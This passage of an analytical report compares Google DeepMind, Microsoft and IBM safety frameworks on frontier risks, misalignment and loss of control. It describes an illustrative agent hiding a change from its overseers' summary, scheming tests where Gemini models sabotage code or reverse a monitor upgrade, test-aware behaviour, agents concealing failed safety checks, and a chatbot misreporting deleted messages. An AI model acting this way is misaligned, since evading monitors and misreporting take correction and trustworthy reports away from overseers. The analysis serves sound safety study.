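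The cyber result was the closest. To design the tests, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided them into phases, and asked experts what each phase cost and how far AI might reduce that cost. The first set of tests contained 12 hard challenges, each a single task, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

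Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of them, but the experts counted both because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. This put the model over the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then tested the model on 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack, in which it has to explore a network, break in, look around and break in again. It completed none of them from start to finish. Based on this evidence, which it described as preliminary, Google DeepMind decided that the model was below the CCL and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

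The decision depends heavily on the second set of challenges. A score of 0 out of 13 may understate the danger, because the CCL concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a human attacker could take over wherever the model gets stuck. Google DeepMind did not report how far the model got in each simulated attack. It also had evidence from external testers, who found that the model was quick at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published frontier frameworks, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

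An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, yet it scored significantly better than the earlier model on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Google DeepMind had revised its framework between the two assessments to focus on expected harm in the real world, so they did not measure the same thing.

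Google DeepMind based the new result on several kinds of evidence. Experts played out attack scenarios and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time, because its answers were not detailed enough to act on. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. External testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four levels.

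Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, which compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet. This is better evidence than a written test, since laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. But the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and Google DeepMind gave no figures for the trial's results.

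In an online study of harmful manipulation, 610 people either talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds or read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's two critical capability levels for machine learning research are the nearest equivalent to Microsoft's autonomy scale. A model reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. This level resembles Microsoft's critical score. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five research engineering tasks that take people several hours each, and gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same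 on the rest. Its overall score was well below the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced the next major model in February 2026 as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, the model again crossed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the CCL. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it crossed no alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had not already crossed, and complained that Google had published only a quick summary of the results. In July 2026, the only full safety report on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page was still the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

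For smaller models, Google DeepMind relies partly on its earlier assessments. The frontier safety section of the *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card refers back to the company's evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the framework, which requires a new assessment of a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier conclusion.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* cards both mention that the company had recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* specifies that the safeguards released with 3.6 Flash concern CBRN misuse and cyberattacks. New safeguards do not show that a model has reached a CCL, since Google DeepMind also added safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

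### Results for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has published much less about how it applies its framework. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a technical report on a reasoning model that Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI, built from scratch and announced in June 2026. Neither the technical report's account of safety testing nor the *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives the model a score of low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft AI states in the technical report that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "are out of scope for this release".

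Microsoft AI did test the model's safety in other ways. During development, red teamers, who play the part of hostile users, tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns. On a separate set of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, the simplest techniques succeeded 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive ones 26.8%. Microsoft AI measured similar rates for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

These tests measure how often the model gives harmful answers, but not how much it could help a weapon-maker who had removed its safeguards, which elicitation is meant to measure. The red teamers also left out tasks in which the model uses tools as an agent, although Microsoft AI advertises it for agentic coding, so the results provide little evidence about its autonomy.

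The simplest explanation for the missing score is that MAI-Thinking-1 was too small to qualify. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a short piece of text). The model uses about 34.7 billion parameters at a time, and Microsoft AI trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning stage, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model begins at 10^26. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but Microsoft AI does not say by how much, so the model could be closer to the European threshold.

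Microsoft may also have screened the model and found no frontier capabilities. The published benchmarks neither confirm this nor rule it out. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but Microsoft's 70% rule excludes benchmarks with scores that high as too easy. The model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, and Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

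A third possibility is that Microsoft carried out a deeper assessment and did not publish the result. This seems less likely, given the statement that such tests were out of scope and the framework's commitment to publish each model's risk classification. If the model was exempt or passed the screening, Microsoft could have said so in a sentence. It did not, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Microsoft applied the frontier framework to MAI-Thinking-1.

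## Where does alignment appear in the Microsoft and Google documents?

Google DeepMind has covered misalignment in its frontier framework, under various names, since February 2025. Microsoft added loss of control to its own framework a year later but has not published any levels for it. Both companies define the danger mainly by a model's capabilities, so a model can cause concern before it shows any sign of unwanted aims. Their responsible AI documents cover parts of the same problem, usually without using the word "alignment".

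### From autonomy to misalignment at Google DeepMind

In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the area closest to alignment was autonomy. The two are different, since a model can work for days without help and still do exactly what its developers intended.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dropped autonomy as a separate area and added deceptive alignment, which it defined as "the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". This definition is broader than METR's, under which the model must also pretend to share its developers' aims. A model that openly resisted being switched off would fit only Google DeepMind's definition. Google DeepMind took no position on how likely such behaviour was.

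Google DeepMind set two critical capability levels for deceptive alignment, based on instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal). At Level 1, a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. For this level, the safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At Level 2, the model might undermine control even with the monitor running. Google DeepMind was still researching a safeguard for Level 2.

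The company also described how it expected to argue that a model was safe. It would argue that a model below Level 1 was incapable of substantially undermining control, and that at Level 1 the monitor would catch any attempt. A red team would test the claim about the monitor with a "control evaluation". If the monitor could no longer pass, the model had by definition reached Level 2.

Google DeepMind wanted these arguments to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This assumption is cautious because the arguments then don't depend on knowing what the model is trying to do. It also means that version 2.0 used the word alignment without requiring anyone to assess how well aligned a model was.

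In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the term "deceptive alignment" with the broader "misalignment". It kept both levels almost word for word but called them "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The levels had no risk acceptance criteria, which are the conditions a model must meet before the company will deploy it. Version 3.0 also changed the description of the monitor from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation" and removed the passage on control evaluations.

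In late 2025, Google DeepMind's written framework set no consequence for the release of a model that reached either misalignment level. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company named four domains where it thought severe risk was most likely, and separately mentioned an exploratory approach to misalignment.

Google DeepMind nevertheless presented version 3.0 as an expansion, and in one respect it was. In the accompanying blog post, Google DeepMind said that the framework now addressed misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Version 2.0 had treated machine learning research as a kind of misuse, with safeguards aimed at people who might abuse the model. Version 3.0 added rules to the machine learning research section for models that could speed up AI development. These rules included "alignment training"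 as a possible safeguard and counted a model's propensities as evidence about its risk.

### The Stealth and Situational Awareness level

Version 3.1, from April 2026, merges misalignment and machine learning research into one domain with two tiers. The lower tier is the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, and the upper tier consists of the two CCLs for machine learning research. Google DeepMind thinks misalignment risks may begin to arise above the TCL and may become severe at the CCLs. A model reaches the lower of the two CCLs when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

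Google DeepMind had already argued in version 3.0 that a model skilled at AI research may also be better able to undermine human control, and that companies may be tempted to deploy it more widely. Such a model may also work on the code that trains or monitors other models, where a hidden change could do lasting damage.

The TCL's definition is nearly identical to the old Level 1 and combines several conditions. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent maintains software at Google overnight and favours a change that its developers would reject.

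- Instrumental reasoning: the agent realises that its change will survive only if the engineers don't notice it.
- Situational awareness: this is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting. The agent finds out that the engineers read a short daily summary and rarely open the full log.
- Stealth: this is the ability to get round basic oversight. The agent makes the change and keeps it out of the summary.
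- "Absent additional mitigations": assessors consider what the model could do before they add safeguards against this particular risk.
- "We cannot rule out": the burden of proof is on the company. Assessors don't have to show that the model would undermine control. If their tests are too weak to exclude it, they should conclude that the model has reached the level.
- "Significantly undermining human control": this is the outcome Google DeepMind wants to prevent. It doesn't say how much lost control is significant.

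All of these conditions concern ability. A model with no tendency to hide anything would still reach the level if it could do what the agent in the example does. The mailbox chatbot that deletes messages and says it archived them would not reach the level on that evidence alone, because its user would find out as soon as she looked for an old message.

In versions 2.0 and 3.0, this description marked a critical level. It now marks only a tracked level, but once a model reaches the TCL, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. A governance body must also accept that risk before an external release or a high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to build Google's security infrastructure or automate AI research. This rule is wider than the one for misuse, which makes sense because a misaligned model could do harm even if no outsider has access to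 it.

Version 3.1 has no equivalent of Level 2, the higher misalignment level in the old scheme. Suppose a model could evade even a monitor that reads its reasoning, but had little ability to do AI research. It would have reached Level 2 before, but now it reaches only the TCL. Google DeepMind would still have to assess the remaining risk and could refuse to deploy the model, but the framework would not require a safety case.

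### Where a model's tendencies count

Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the TCL if safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm from misalignment a material risk. The second condition is the only rule in either company's frontier framework that lets good alignment replace safeguards. It does not apply at the CCLs for machine learning research, where propensities are one consideration among several.

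The same part of version 3.1 lists alignment training as a possible safeguard, along with monitoring, auditing and limits on what the model can access. Google DeepMind says safeguards "may include" these measures, so none of them is compulsory. No entry in the framework's glossary explains what alignment is or what alignment training should train a model to do.

Google DeepMind assesses a model's abilities first and applies its rules on propensities only if the model reaches a threshold, which limits how much alignment matters. A less able model with worse propensities would pass without being subject to those rules. The company can defend this by arguing that such a model could not do much damage, at least of the severe kind that the framework covers. But the framework leaves ordinary misalignment, like the chatbot's, to Google's other rules.

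The rule on propensities also depends on evidence that is hard to get. Microsoft reports that the reasoning models its researchers studied changed their behaviour when they detected a test. The models were also more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as hypothetical or free of consequences. A company could therefore observe good behaviour in many tests and still be wrong about how the model behaves with real users.

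### Scheming tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Tests of this kind exist for at least one 2026 model. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, covers Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Gemini 3.0 models. Each model gets a coding task in which it could sabotage the code while appearing to do its job.

In one test, the model reviews several changes to some software. One change upgrades the model that the software uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model might recognise that the software monitors models like itself, and look for an excuse to reverse the upgrade. In some versions of the tests, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. In others, they encouraged it to think about its situation.

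Sabotage in the versions that prompt the model with a hidden goal is weak evidence of misalignment, since the model is arguably pursuing the goal it was given. It is better evidence of what the model could do if it acquired such a goal another way. The versions without these prompts are better evidence of the model's natural tendencies.

In a comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader noted that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 3.0 and 2.5, and asked whether it was less well aligned or better at recognising opportunities to scheme. The finding doesn't show which, because a model can reason about an opportunity to deceive and then decline it, and a more capable model will probably notice more such opportunities.

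The reader also pointed out that the models committed less sabotage when the researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the prompt. Awareness of being tested sometimes made the models behave more safely, but in other cases a model reasoned that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it should pass. These results make it harder to conclude that any model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities, because a model's behavior in tests depends partly on how the testers word the task.

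### Loss of control at Microsoft

The first version of Microsoft's framework tracked three capabilities, and loss of control was not one of them. Microsoft left "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research without listing them, so they may have included loss of control. Microsoft said it used automated monitoring of chains of thought where appropriate, but it mentioned this alongside monitoring for abuse by customers and did not connect it with a model's possible goals.

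In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as a model's "ability to undermine effective human control through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that, once deployed, the model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". Microsoft does not explain the three mechanisms. A model might be adaptive if it changed tactics whenever its operators tightened a control, deceptive if it concealed what it was doing, and self-reinforcing if it used access it had gained to get more access.

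Microsoft's definition also describes an ability, but it is harder to meet than Google DeepMind's TCL. A model reaches the TCL when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine control, whereas Microsoft's definition requires that people can no longer reliably control the model at all. The wording is otherwise similar. Google DeepMind had written about the ability to "direct, modify or shut down" models five months earlier, and both companies may have drawn on the European Union's Code of Practice, which Microsoft cites in its change log.

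Microsoft's 2026 text no longer mentions monitoring chains of thought, though the company may still do it. The same update added loss of control, the risk for which Google DeepMind had proposed such monitoring.

Microsoft's procedure calls for a score on every tracked capability, based on levels in an appendix. For loss of control, the appendix has only two sentences about research still under way.

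An assessor could not complete the procedure as written, because showing that a model's loss-of-control risk is low or medium requires a description of those levels. Microsoft's promise to pause over a risk it cannot reduce could cover loss of control, but without those descriptions it is unclear what result would lead to a pause.

Microsoft sets no levels for harmful manipulation or loss of control. It does ban customers from using its generative AI to manipulate people, but a ban on customers would do little about loss of control, because the problem there is the model's behaviour. The scale for advanced autonomy covers some of the risk, since a model that can work alone for days has more chance to escape supervision, but a highly autonomous model may still be easy to switch off.

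In its change log, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as a one-year update "following finalization" of the EU Code of Practice and of laws in New York and California. It explicitly connects regulation with the changes to how often it updates the framework and which models the framework covers. It gives no separate reason in the entry for loss of control and harmful manipulation, but lists that entry under the same heading.

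Seven months later, Microsoft wrote in its transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and made its existing practice more transparent. This could mean that Microsoft was already examining models for loss of control and had not said so, or that adding the term did not change what assessors do. The missing levels fit the second reading better, although researchers could have been studying the risk informally before anyone had agreed on a scale. The same report also describes the update as a way of deepening Microsoft's readiness "to address loss of control risks", which suggests at least some change.

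MAI-Thinking-1 is the main test case so far, and its report lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main risks. Agentic risks could include loss of control, but Microsoft published no frontier scores for the model, so it can't be compared with the Gemini results.

### Related rules in the responsible AI documents

Goal A5 of Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires teams to test whether people can oversee a system and intervene, while the frontier framework addresses whether a model could defeat their efforts. A product needs both checks, because a stop button is useless if nobody can find it or if the agent can disable it.

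The security rules for agents come closer to the frontier definition. According to Microsoft, the rebuilt Standard aligns closely with its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of requirements for writing secure software. The updated lifecycle covers permissions, logging and "reliable shutdown mechanisms" for AI systems. In workshops, Microsoft has also taught more than 3,000 engineers to look for agents that misuse tools, gain permissions they should not have, or interfere with other agents. An agent might do any of these things because an attacker tricked it, it made a mistake, or it was pursuing an aim of its own. The same safeguard can work in all three cases, so a security team doesn't have to determine the cause.

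Microsoft gives users some of this control in its consumer products. Users of Browse with Copilot, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, can watch its actions as they happen and interrupt it or take over. Administrators can block or delete agents in their organisation. These measures limit the damage from misalignment if someone notices it.

Goal A3, fitness for purpose, concerns whether the system does what it is meant to do. But it does not distinguish a hiring tool that predicts job performance badly from one that predicts it well but has learned to favour something else.

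The nearest thing to an alignment test in Microsoft's responsible AI work is a test of task adherence, which is whether an agent sticks to the task it was given. The developers of Copilot Cowork tested for it, and Microsoft offers similar tests to customers through its Foundry platform. These tests cover the final outcome and the steps the agent took.

ASSERT, a free tool that Microsoft released in June 2026, lets developers test agents against their own rules. Developers write a rule in plain language, such as "the agent must ask before deleting anything". ASSERT breaks the rule down into types of behaviour, generates test cases, runs them on the agent and scores the results against the original rule. Developers can repeat the tests after release, when an agent may start to drift from its task.

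A test like this could catch the mailbox chatbot's failure. A tester could ask it to archive 50 messages in a sample mailbox, then check whether the messages were in the archive and whether the chatbot's report matched what it had done. If it failed, she still would not know why. Microsoft calls task adherence a capability, and an agent can lose track of a task because it handles long tasks poorly. But the tests also record what the agent does in normal use, which is evidence of its propensities. To tell whether the failure came from a limited capability or a propensity, she might repeat the task with clearer instructions, or check whether the chatbot could archive messages correctly when nothing else competed with the request.

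Microsoft has not published a pass mark for task adherence or said whether the rebuilt Standard requires every agent to pass such a test. The frontier framework, which the Standard is meant to match, also sets no pass mark for loss of control.

Google's 2025 AI Principles come closest to the usual meaning of alignment. Google promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with user goals", as well as with social responsibility and international law. This promise covers all of Google's AI, including products far too simple to fall under the frontier framework. But Google gives no test for whether a product meets it, and does not say what should happen when a user's goals conflict with social responsibility.

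### Other uses of the word

Searching the documents for the word "alignment" would be misleading. Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, for example, uses methods from social science to study how to measure the behaviour and risks of AI systems. It has found serious flaws in common red-teaming measures and in using one AI system to grade another. The center mainly studies whether measurements are valid, although its methods did contribute to ASSERT.

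Microsoft also writes that MAI-Image-1, tested without its safety filters, could produce "harmful or misaligned outputs" in response to hostile prompts. The testers had asked for these pictures, which broke Microsoft's content rules, so the model was following its users' wishes against those of its developers. Microsoft also lists a research project on "cultural misalignment in AI agents", which presumably concerns how well agents suit people from different cultures. Most of its other references to alignment are about making policies consistent with laws or with each other.

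### The terms compared

The table leaves out these unrelated uses. "Threshold" means a described level that leads to further action under the company's rules.

| Document | Exact term | Capability or propensity | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | None; autonomy is the nearest area | Capability | No threshold for misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "Deceptive alignment" | Capability | Two CCLs, with a monitor as the safeguard for the lower one |
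| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Misalignment" | Capability | Two illustrative CCLs without acceptance criteria |
| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | "Alignment training" | Propensity | None of its own; an optional safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Stealth and Situational Awareness" | Capability | A TCL with rules for accepting the risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Propensities" | Propensity | No separate threshold; can justify deployment at the TCL |
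| Microsoft, frontier framework 2025 | None; "advanced autonomy" is the nearest term | Capability | Four levels for autonomy |
| Microsoft, frontier framework 2026 | "Loss of control" | Capability | No levels; Microsoft is still researching tests |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2022 | "Human oversight and control" | Neither; concerns what people can do | A test with criteria set by the team |
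| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2022 | "Fit for purpose" | Mostly capability | Evidence for each intended use |
| Microsoft, transparency report 2026 | "Task adherence" | Both | Tests, but no published pass mark |
| Google, AI Principles 2025 | "Align with user goals" | Neither; concerns oversight | None |

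## How does IBM treat frontier risk and alignment?

Like Microsoft and Google, IBM promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish a frontier safety framework, but the document it published mostly describes its existing responsible AI governance. IBM does name misalignment in a public catalogue of AI risks that covers ordinary business products, contrary to the usual claim that companies address misalignment in frontier frameworks rather than in responsible AI standards.

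### Principles, pillars and the board

IBM announced its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018. IBM's current web page on responsible technology lists three principles: technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent. The Pillars of Trustworthy AI are the properties IBM wants its systems to have. In a review of its governance, IBM (2024) listed five: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy.

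IBM's current page has only four pillars. IBM has merged explainability into transparency and renamed fairness "Fairness and Human Value Alignment". Under this renamed pillar, a system's behaviour "should align with relevant human values", for example by not generating hateful content or carrying out harmful actions.

IBM uses "alignment" differently from the usual sense, which concerns what developers and users intend. A chatbot that writes an abusive message at a user's request does what the user intended but fails IBM's pillar. The chatbot that deleted a user's messages clearly went against her intentions, but it is less obvious which human value, other than honesty, it violated.

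The body that applies these principles began as the AI Ethics Board. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, IBM originally promised a board that would "discuss, advise and guide". By 2024, the board's mission was "governance and decision-making", and a committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversaw it. IBM says this committee also helps set the company's risk tolerance.

Each business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, employees trained in AI ethics who do the first review of proposed uses. They look at the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it might later be used for another, harmful purpose. They then set guardrails and, where necessary, forward the case to the board. As with Microsoft's Sensitive Use review, the assessment starts from a use and its likely effects. IBM's 2024 account does not list the criteria for forwarding a case.

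The Integrated Governance Program connects this review with the rest of the company's compliance work. IBM built it by expanding its privacy programme, so that business units could meet new AI rules through processes they already followed. It includes an AI Baseline, a set of common principles drawn from regulations and voluntary commitments. IBM does not specify whether those include the Seoul commitments.

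IBM has since confirmed that the AI Ethics Board is now the Responsible Technology Board, but gave no date or reason for the change. It probably came after March 2025, when a paper from the board still used the old name. The new name may describe work the board was already doing rather than a wider remit. IBM now describes the board as overseeing "AI and other emerging technologies", which include quantum computing, but the board's 2024 mission already covered "AI (and other technologies)". IBM's description of the renamed board includes no specific role in frontier safety.

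### The response to Seoul

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), posted on its news site on 7 February, is the closest thing the company has to a frontier safety framework. Google DeepMind had released version 2.0 of its framework three days earlier. IBM subtitled the post "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework" and began it by mentioning that it had signed the Seoul commitments.

IBM's post offers "more details" about how the company's governance and culture support responsible AI and fit the "core objectives" of the commitments, but IBM does not present the post as the framework it promised. Most of the details cover what IBM already had in place, such as its principles, pillars, governance programme and open-source projects.

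The post has no capability thresholds, no commitment to pause the development or release of a model, and no mention of loss of control. The word "alignment" appears only in the name of a training step for Granite, IBM's family of language models. IBM addresses the promises about internal responsibilities and openness, but it does not separate severe risks from the "wide spectrum of risks" that its governance is meant to reduce.

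IBM also describes AI as a tool whose behaviour depends on how people build, train and use it. This is true even of a misaligned model, whose aims would come from its training. But developers can't always predict a model's behaviour from its training, so they need to test the finished model for unwanted tendencies. The post doesn't describe any such tests.

IBM is missing from METR's list of twelve policies, the latest edition of which apparently dates from December 2025. Twenty companies, including IBM, had made the Seoul commitments by then, so at least seven other signatories were missing too.

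METR describes the twelve policies it counts as protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and reducing those risks, and IBM's post contains no such protocol. The lack of capability thresholds does not explain IBM's absence, because METR found them in only nine of the twelve policies. METR counts the policy of Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, even though it has no thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Cohere's policy does cover the security of model weights and safeguards for deployment.

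### Misaligned actions in the Risk Atlas

IBM's Risk Atlas is a free online catalogue of AI risks, which covered more than 60 in late 2024. IBM has also built it into watsonx.governance, the software it sells for managing AI risk. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can use the catalogue to decide which risks apply to its project and plan how to reduce them with tools, human oversight or both. If a risk does not apply, the company can record that as evidence that it considered it.

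On the day of IBM's Seoul post, the index of IBM's *AI risk atlas* had no tag for agentic risks. The board described these risks the following month in IBM's *AI agents* (2025), and by late May they were in the atlas. One entry, IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, covers actions by agents that are "not aligned with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines and policies". IBM gives five ways this can happen, illustrated here with invented examples:

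- The agent applies a learned goal where it doesn't belong. An agent that has learned to keep a sales inbox empty might do the same for a legal department that has to preserve every message.
- Someone uses the agent for a purpose it was not meant for, such as using a scheduling assistant to decide which employees to dismiss.
- The agent chooses resources or tools in a biased way. It might look for suppliers in only one region's directory.
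- The agent uses deceptive tactics to reach its goal. Told to finish a project on time, it might conceal a failed safety check.
- The agent compromises its values to work with another agent or tool. It might hand over private customer data because the other agent won't continue without it.

Misapplied goals and deception are standard examples of misalignment. Using an agent for the wrong purpose is human error. Biased choices could equally come under fairness, where IBM has a separate entry for discriminatory actions.

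IBM says an agent may develop a capacity for scheming "based on the instructions given within a specific context". This resembles the Gemini tests in which researchers put a hidden goal in the prompt. It is a narrower concern than scheming by a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and pursues it without being told to. But IBM presents the five cases as examples, using "such as", and its definition is broad enough to cover such a model.

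The atlas also has an entry for function-calling hallucination, which occurs when an agent calls the wrong software tool or gives the right one the wrong instructions. This entry would cover the mailbox chatbot if it deleted messages because it confused the delete and archive functions, while the entry on misaligned actions would apply if its goal was to empty the mailbox and it hid the deletions from the user. The atlas distinguishes an error from a wrong aim more clearly than Microsoft's 2022 Standard does, although the entry on misaligned actions gives no test for telling them apart.

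IBM has no frontier framework, but its responsible AI taxonomy lists misaligned actions alongside bias, privacy and copyright, so alignment does not appear only in frontier frameworks. A taxonomy requires less of a team than a standard does, though. The entry on misaligned actions sets no threshold, assigns nobody to check for them and specifies no response if someone finds them. IBM's only explanation of why they matter is that they can "adversely impact or harm people".

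IBM also uses "value alignment" for much milder problems. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the atlas's software tools, includes toxic output under value alignment. A customer who asks whether a product has passed its value alignment checks could therefore be told yes when the checks covered only abusive language. IBM's *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI* uses "alignment" to mean consistency with an organisation's values, which people can help maintain by checking what agents do.

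IBM's closest entry to loss of control is *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI*. It warns that agents might shift "decision, thinking, and control from humans to machines", but IBM classifies this as a societal impact. IBM is concerned that people will make fewer choices and think less critically, which could happen with an agent that obeys every instruction and is easy to switch off. None of the risks in the March 2025 paper describes an agent that actively resists control.

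The same paper does discuss attacks that change an agent's goals. In one example, a user asks an agent to post questions about a product, and an attacker gets it to post positive reviews instead. IBM classifies this under robustness. Better security could prevent such an attack, but it would not help if the agent had acquired the wrong goal in training.

IBM has a short entry, "Dangerous use", on the kind of misuse that frontier frameworks cover. It says that models can learn from public information how to harm people, and that a model with this potential must be "carefully evaluated" and "properly governed". IBM does not say how much dangerous help would be too much, so a developer could not use the entry to decide whether to release a model.

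*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the atlas among the "most operationally serious" published frameworks and singles out its agentic category. This outside evidence is useful but not fully independent, since IBM's open-source tools for the atlas incorporate the Eticas taxonomy. The paper criticises IBM for sorting risks by the stage at which they arise, such as input or output, because regulators organise them by type of harm. An employee checking the atlas against a law would have to match the risks one by one.

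### How IBM tests and documents Granite

IBM released a family of Granite models as open source in May 2024. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide*, published that October, explains the choices behind them and calls the Risk Atlas a cornerstone of IBM's approach. IBM describes four steps in developing a model: data preparation, training and alignment, evaluation and screening for vulnerabilities, and continuous improvement based on feedback.

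The first step can also affect alignment. Bagehorn and colleagues warn under "Improper data curation" that badly labelled or conflicting data can produce a model that does not behave "in accordance with the intended values", and that later corrections may not be enough. This is a good reason to keep records of where training data came from, as IBM does, though the records alone cannot show which behaviour a model learned from the data.

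IBM also provides Granite Guardian, a set of models that check users' prompts and the responses to them for risks. A business could run one alongside its chatbot to catch abusive language or attempted jailbreaks. The model would not reveal whether an agent had reported its actions truthfully unless it also had a record of what the agent did.

IBM's consultants examine the full record of an agent's actions and check whether each one moved it towards its goal. They also test the agent's components separately and together, and give it only the tools it needs. Without a delete function, the mailbox chatbot could not have deleted anything, and a record of its actions would have shown that its report was false. IBM also makes agents act with the permissions of the person using them, but that would not have stopped the chatbot, because the user is allowed to delete her own messages.

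In its March 2025 paper, IBM also says that watsonx.governance can help confirm that agents are "acting appropriately". IBM names faithfulness, context relevance and answer similarity as measures, which mainly assess the quality of an answer, such as whether the material the system consulted supports it. An agent could give an accurate answer and still take an action its user did not want. IBM said it would add more measures for agents.

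IBM's February 2025 post gives no test results for any of the risks in the Microsoft and Google DeepMind frameworks. IBM also does not appear to have published a study of whether Granite schemes, or of how much it would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. IBM cites Stanford University's recognition of Granite as one of the world's most transparent language models. That recognition is evidence of what IBM discloses, such as its data sources and training methods, but it doesn't show that IBM has tested Granite for these dangers.

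The lack of results matters more because Granite is open. Once people have downloaded a model, IBM can't take the copies back or force anyone to install a fix, and users can train away its refusals. IBM argues that openness encourages outsiders to examine its models, making it more likely that someone will find and fix a vulnerability, which is reasonable for many flaws. But if IBM ever released a model with dangerous capabilities, it would have few ways to limit the damage, so the tests before release would be especially important.

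### Two readings of IBM's choice

On a charitable reading, a company with smaller models for business customers doesn't need a frontier policy. IBM sells to governments and to firms in areas such as finance, telecommunications and healthcare. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a seventeenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Testing such a model as thoroughly as Google DeepMind tests Gemini would probably be a poor use of specialists' time.

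This reading also fits IBM's long-standing position on regulation. It wants governments to regulate the risks of AI rather than the algorithms, and it opposes licences for developers. If risk depends mainly on use, reviewing each use is a better safeguard than setting a capability threshold.

Ordinary misalignment can also do harm in a business product that has no frontier capabilities. IBM's agent that answers employees' HR questions handles around 10.1 million interactions a year. If it misreported its actions in one interaction in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false reports a year. A frontier framework would probably not catch them, but an entry on misaligned actions might at least prompt the team to look for them.

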